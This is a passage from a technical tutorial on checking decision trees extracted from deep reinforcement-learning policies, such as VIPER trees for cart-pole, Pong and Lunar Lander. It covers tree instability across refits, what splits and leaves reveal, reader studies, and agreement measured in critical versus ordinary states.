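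The tree could get a perfect score despite the flaw because the score covers only the episodes played. The network's score is an average over 50 episodes. If the tree also played 50 and lost from 5 per cent of starting positions, it would still have had an 8 per cent chance of a perfect score. The solver checks every start in which the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving down. In toy Pong, the same actions from the same start always have the same result, so the tree and the network must have acted differently somewhere along the losing path, despite their equal returns.

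Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test to the tree, and the other leaves the tree unchanged but makes the paddle one unit longer. The solver proved that the tree never loses with either repair. With the longer paddle, the tree may still oscillate but catch the ball anyway, so the proof for that repair does not make the tree a better description of the network. Neither proof covers the network, and the researchers say they cannot know whether the network has other flaws.

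The tree and the network can also share a fault. On cart-pole, the first extracted tree and its network both achieved the full return, but neither was stable. A fault in a tree is therefore a reason to test the network for the same fault.

### What the parts of a tree can show

A feature that never appears in the tree may still matter to the network. It may affect only states with little weight, the tree may be too small to include it, or the tree may never have received it as an input. A correlated feature can also take its place. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, noticed this possibility on cart-pole. Their episodes all started from similar positions, so the cart's position and velocity were highly correlated, and a policy could use either one to choose its action. If the network responds to position, CART may build a tree that tests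 velocity instead, and that tree may fail when episodes start elsewhere.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) give an example from Lunar Lander in *ReShap*. They calculated Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its input features, and fitted trees to the states the network visited. For their PPO network, the lander's vertical velocity had the largest average effect and its altitude the second largest. Yet the path they trace through the tree diagram tests vertical velocity twice, angular velocity once and altitude not at all. The two results are compatible because the Shapley values are averages over many states and the diagram shows only the first three levels of the tree. The published return and agreement are for the full tree, so they don't apply to the smaller policy shown in the diagram.

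A threshold in the tree is not necessarily a value at which the network changes its action. Vasic and colleagues mapped three cart-pole policies, with the cart's position and the pole's angle fixed at zero. The border between "left" and "right" slopes in the network's map, while VIPER's tree approximates it with horizontal and vertical lines. Each threshold sets the position of one of these lines, and a slightly larger tree might put the line somewhere else.

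A leaf's sample count can also overstate how many different states it contains. If VIPER draws 100,000 samples from a dataset of the same size with an average gap weight of 0.75, a state with a weight of 100 gets about 133 copies. A leaf with 400 samples may therefore contain only three different states, perhaps from consecutive steps of one episode. Judging a branch for a rarely visited region requires counting its distinct states and the episodes they came from.

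A uniform leaf also doesn't show that the network was confident. One leaf in Qian and colleagues' tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man holds 76,141 samples, and the network took the same action in 99.7 per cent of them. They used a language model to put the tree into words, and its output described this as a high-certainty decision by the agent. But the labels record only which action the network chose. If the network had given that action a probability of 0.51 in each of those samples and always taken its most probable action, the leaf would look the same.

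The gap weights are meant to allow low agreement in ordinary states, so the tree's branches for those states are weak evidence of the network's habits. A reader interested in those habits, as well as in decisions that strongly affect reward, would benefit from also extracting an unweighted tree.

### One network, many trees

Two extractions from the same model can produce different trees. The clearest measurements come from ordinary prediction tasks. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted ten trees from a random forest (a model that combines many trees) that predicts diabetes risk. They compared the trees in pairs and counted two nodes as equal only if both the feature and the threshold matched. On average, 52 per cent of nodes matched with 2,000 samples per node and 67 per cent with 20,000. For an older extraction method, the figures were 22 and 25 per cent.

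*Approximation Trees* (2018) reports a more extreme result from 100 extractions per random forest. With the simpler of two methods, almost every six-layer tree had a unique structure. The other method, which added samples until it could choose each split with a set level of confidence, produced a few dominant structures.

These methods can generate as many labelled examples as they need from a fixed distribution. In VIPER, each tree affects which states the next round collects, so a chance difference in an early round can carry over into later ones. Resampling adds more variation. VIPER's trees may therefore be less stable than these figures suggest.

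Some of the instability may come from the network. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) describes a training penalty that makes networks easier to approximate with a small tree. With a strong penalty, seven of ten runs gave trees with the same structure, and the other three gave similar trees. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. Each run started from new random weights, so the comparison can't separate differences between networks from differences between extractions.

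Trees with different tests can still describe the same behaviour. In the XOR problem, one perfect tree tests x and then y, while another tests y and then x. Their tests differ at every position, but the trees always choose the same action. A reader could rely on either tree to predict what the teacher does in each quarter of the square, but neither shows which feature the teacher uses first.

### How well people read extracted trees

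Kohler and colleagues distinguish between working out a policy's action in one state and reading the whole policy. A large tree can be easy to use for the first task, because each decision follows a single path, but impractical for the second. They cite an argument that a compact neural network may be easier to read in full than a very deep tree. They assess readability without human readers, by measuring the time a computer takes to choose an action and the size of the policy in bytes. Ringer and Tokic also judge readability without readers and say that user studies are still necessary.

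Bastani, Kim and Bastani tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Most participants answered each question about a 15-node cart-pole tree correctly, including one on whether the tree's action depends on the cart's position. In the diabetes task, when asked which conditions applied to a group of patients, 91 per cent answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65 per cent with a list of rules.

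Two recent studies asked people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) had 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues had 50. Qian and colleagues' questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree they name as the basis for the questions starts with a test on feature 13. The features and the size of the numbers match the 2025 tree instead, so the answers probably concern that tree. The features in both trees are unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so a participant can follow a path to "action 7" without learning whether it has anything to do with a ghost.

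*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports a user study in which 19 AI experts chose which of four Pong policies they considered most interpretable. The experts were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, so their answers are first impressions.

None of these studies asked participants to predict the network's actions from the tree. Someone can read a tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network. For most of their questions, Bastani, Kim and Bastani computed the answer from both the tree and the original model under the same conditions. The two answers matched on all the cart-pole questions and on all four diabetes questions they checked.

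### Refitting the tree

The first check is to extract the tree again, perhaps ten times, with new random seeds. Changing only the resampling seed shows how much the fit depends on chance, while repeating the whole VIPER run also tests how the states are collected. Merging neighbouring leaves that have the same action before comparing the trees, as *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* does for VIPER's trees, removes tests that don't affect the policy.

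*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) proposes measuring a split's stability by how often each feature is chosen and how much the threshold varies when the feature is the same. The upper splits are a good place to start. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) counts the most common features in the first three splits. In one of its medical tasks, the tumour's grade was the first feature tested in only 47 per cent of trees.

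If the tree's first feature changes between extraction runs, the tree does not support a claim that the network relies mainly on that feature. If only the threshold changes, the reader should not attach meaning to its exact value. The user should also compare the trees' actions on the same states, since trees with different tests may give the same policy. A solver can compare two trees exactly by searching for an input on which their actions differ, but Vasic and colleagues note that this approach does not scale to neural networks of any reasonable size. Even ten trees that agree can all make the same mistake if the same states are missing from their data.

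The next check is to refit the final tree without gap weights, using the same dataset and size limit. Kohler and colleagues' algorithm has a switch that sets all the weights to 1, but rerunning the full loop with it would also change which states the trees visit. A branch that appears only with weights probably exists because mistakes there are costly, even if the states are rare. With a policy-gradient teacher, the branch may instead reflect the network's confidence. A branch that appears only without weights describes frequent network behavior that has little effect on the return.

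In the first ten-state example of gap weighting, CART tested the pole's angle first when the states were weighted and the cart's position first when they were not. The teacher's ten actions were the same both times, so the difference came from the weights. A reader would be mistaken to take the first test as the teacher's main consideration.

### Measuring agreement in four groups

A single agreement rate can hide errors that affect performance. On Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues' tree agreed with a deep Q-network in 78.0 per cent of states but achieved only 45.6 per cent of the network's return. A logistic regression agreed in 73.0 per cent of states and achieved 198.4 per cent of the network's return. In the 2025 study, one student with 82.9 per cent agreement performed poorly, while another with 54.7 per cent outperformed its teacher.

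High agreement can also be trivial. In the game Road Runner, one of Qian and colleagues' networks took the same action in all 278,159 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly. A useful baseline for agreement is the share of states in which the teacher takes its most common action, since a single leaf can always match that share.

It is more informative to measure agreement separately in critical and ordinary states, and in states from the teacher's and the student's episodes. The states should come from fresh episodes, without resampled copies, and the user should set the cut-off for critical states in advance, for instance at the highest 5 per cent of gap weights. An invented result might look like this:

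| States | Visited by the teacher | Visited by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 99% | 62% |
| Ordinary | 81% | 78% |

If the tree only has to perform well, the figures for ordinary states are no cause for concern. The 62 per cent agreement in critical states is a problem, because the tree gets into dangerous situations and often does not act there as the network would. This would barely show in overall agreement. If 2 per cent of the states the tree visits are critical, raising agreement in them from 62 to 99 per cent would increase agreement across all the states it visits only from 77.7 to 78.4 per cent.

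Low agreement in critical states that the network itself reaches would suggest that the tree is too small or lacks information the network uses. If agreement is low only in states the tree reaches, the tree may have entered situations that were rare in the network's training, where the network's labels may be poor.

### Testing a branch on the network

When refits disagree about a branch, or a conclusion depends on it, the user can collect new states that pass every test on its path and run the network on them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani's check for predictions uses the model's most common answer under the given conditions. A branch would pass this check even if the network agreed with it in only 51 per cent of states, so it is better to report the share of states where they agree.

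If a feature is missing from the tree, one can check whether the network's action varies with it across states in a single leaf. If the action varies, the feature may matter to the network or may only be correlated with one that does. Changing that feature alone in the network's input distinguishes these cases, but it can create states that never occur in the environment. Qian and colleagues warn that hiding features from a network carries the same risk.

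To check whether the network shares a suspected fault, the user runs it for a full episode from the starting state from which the tree failed. If the network also fails, it shares the fault, as with the unstable cart-pole controllers. If it succeeds, as in toy Pong, the user can locate the tree's decisive mistake by replaying the failed episode and handing control to the network one step later each time. The mistake comes just after the last handover from which the network still succeeds. One successful episode does not show that the network is free of similar faults, so the user should also test a range of nearby starting states.
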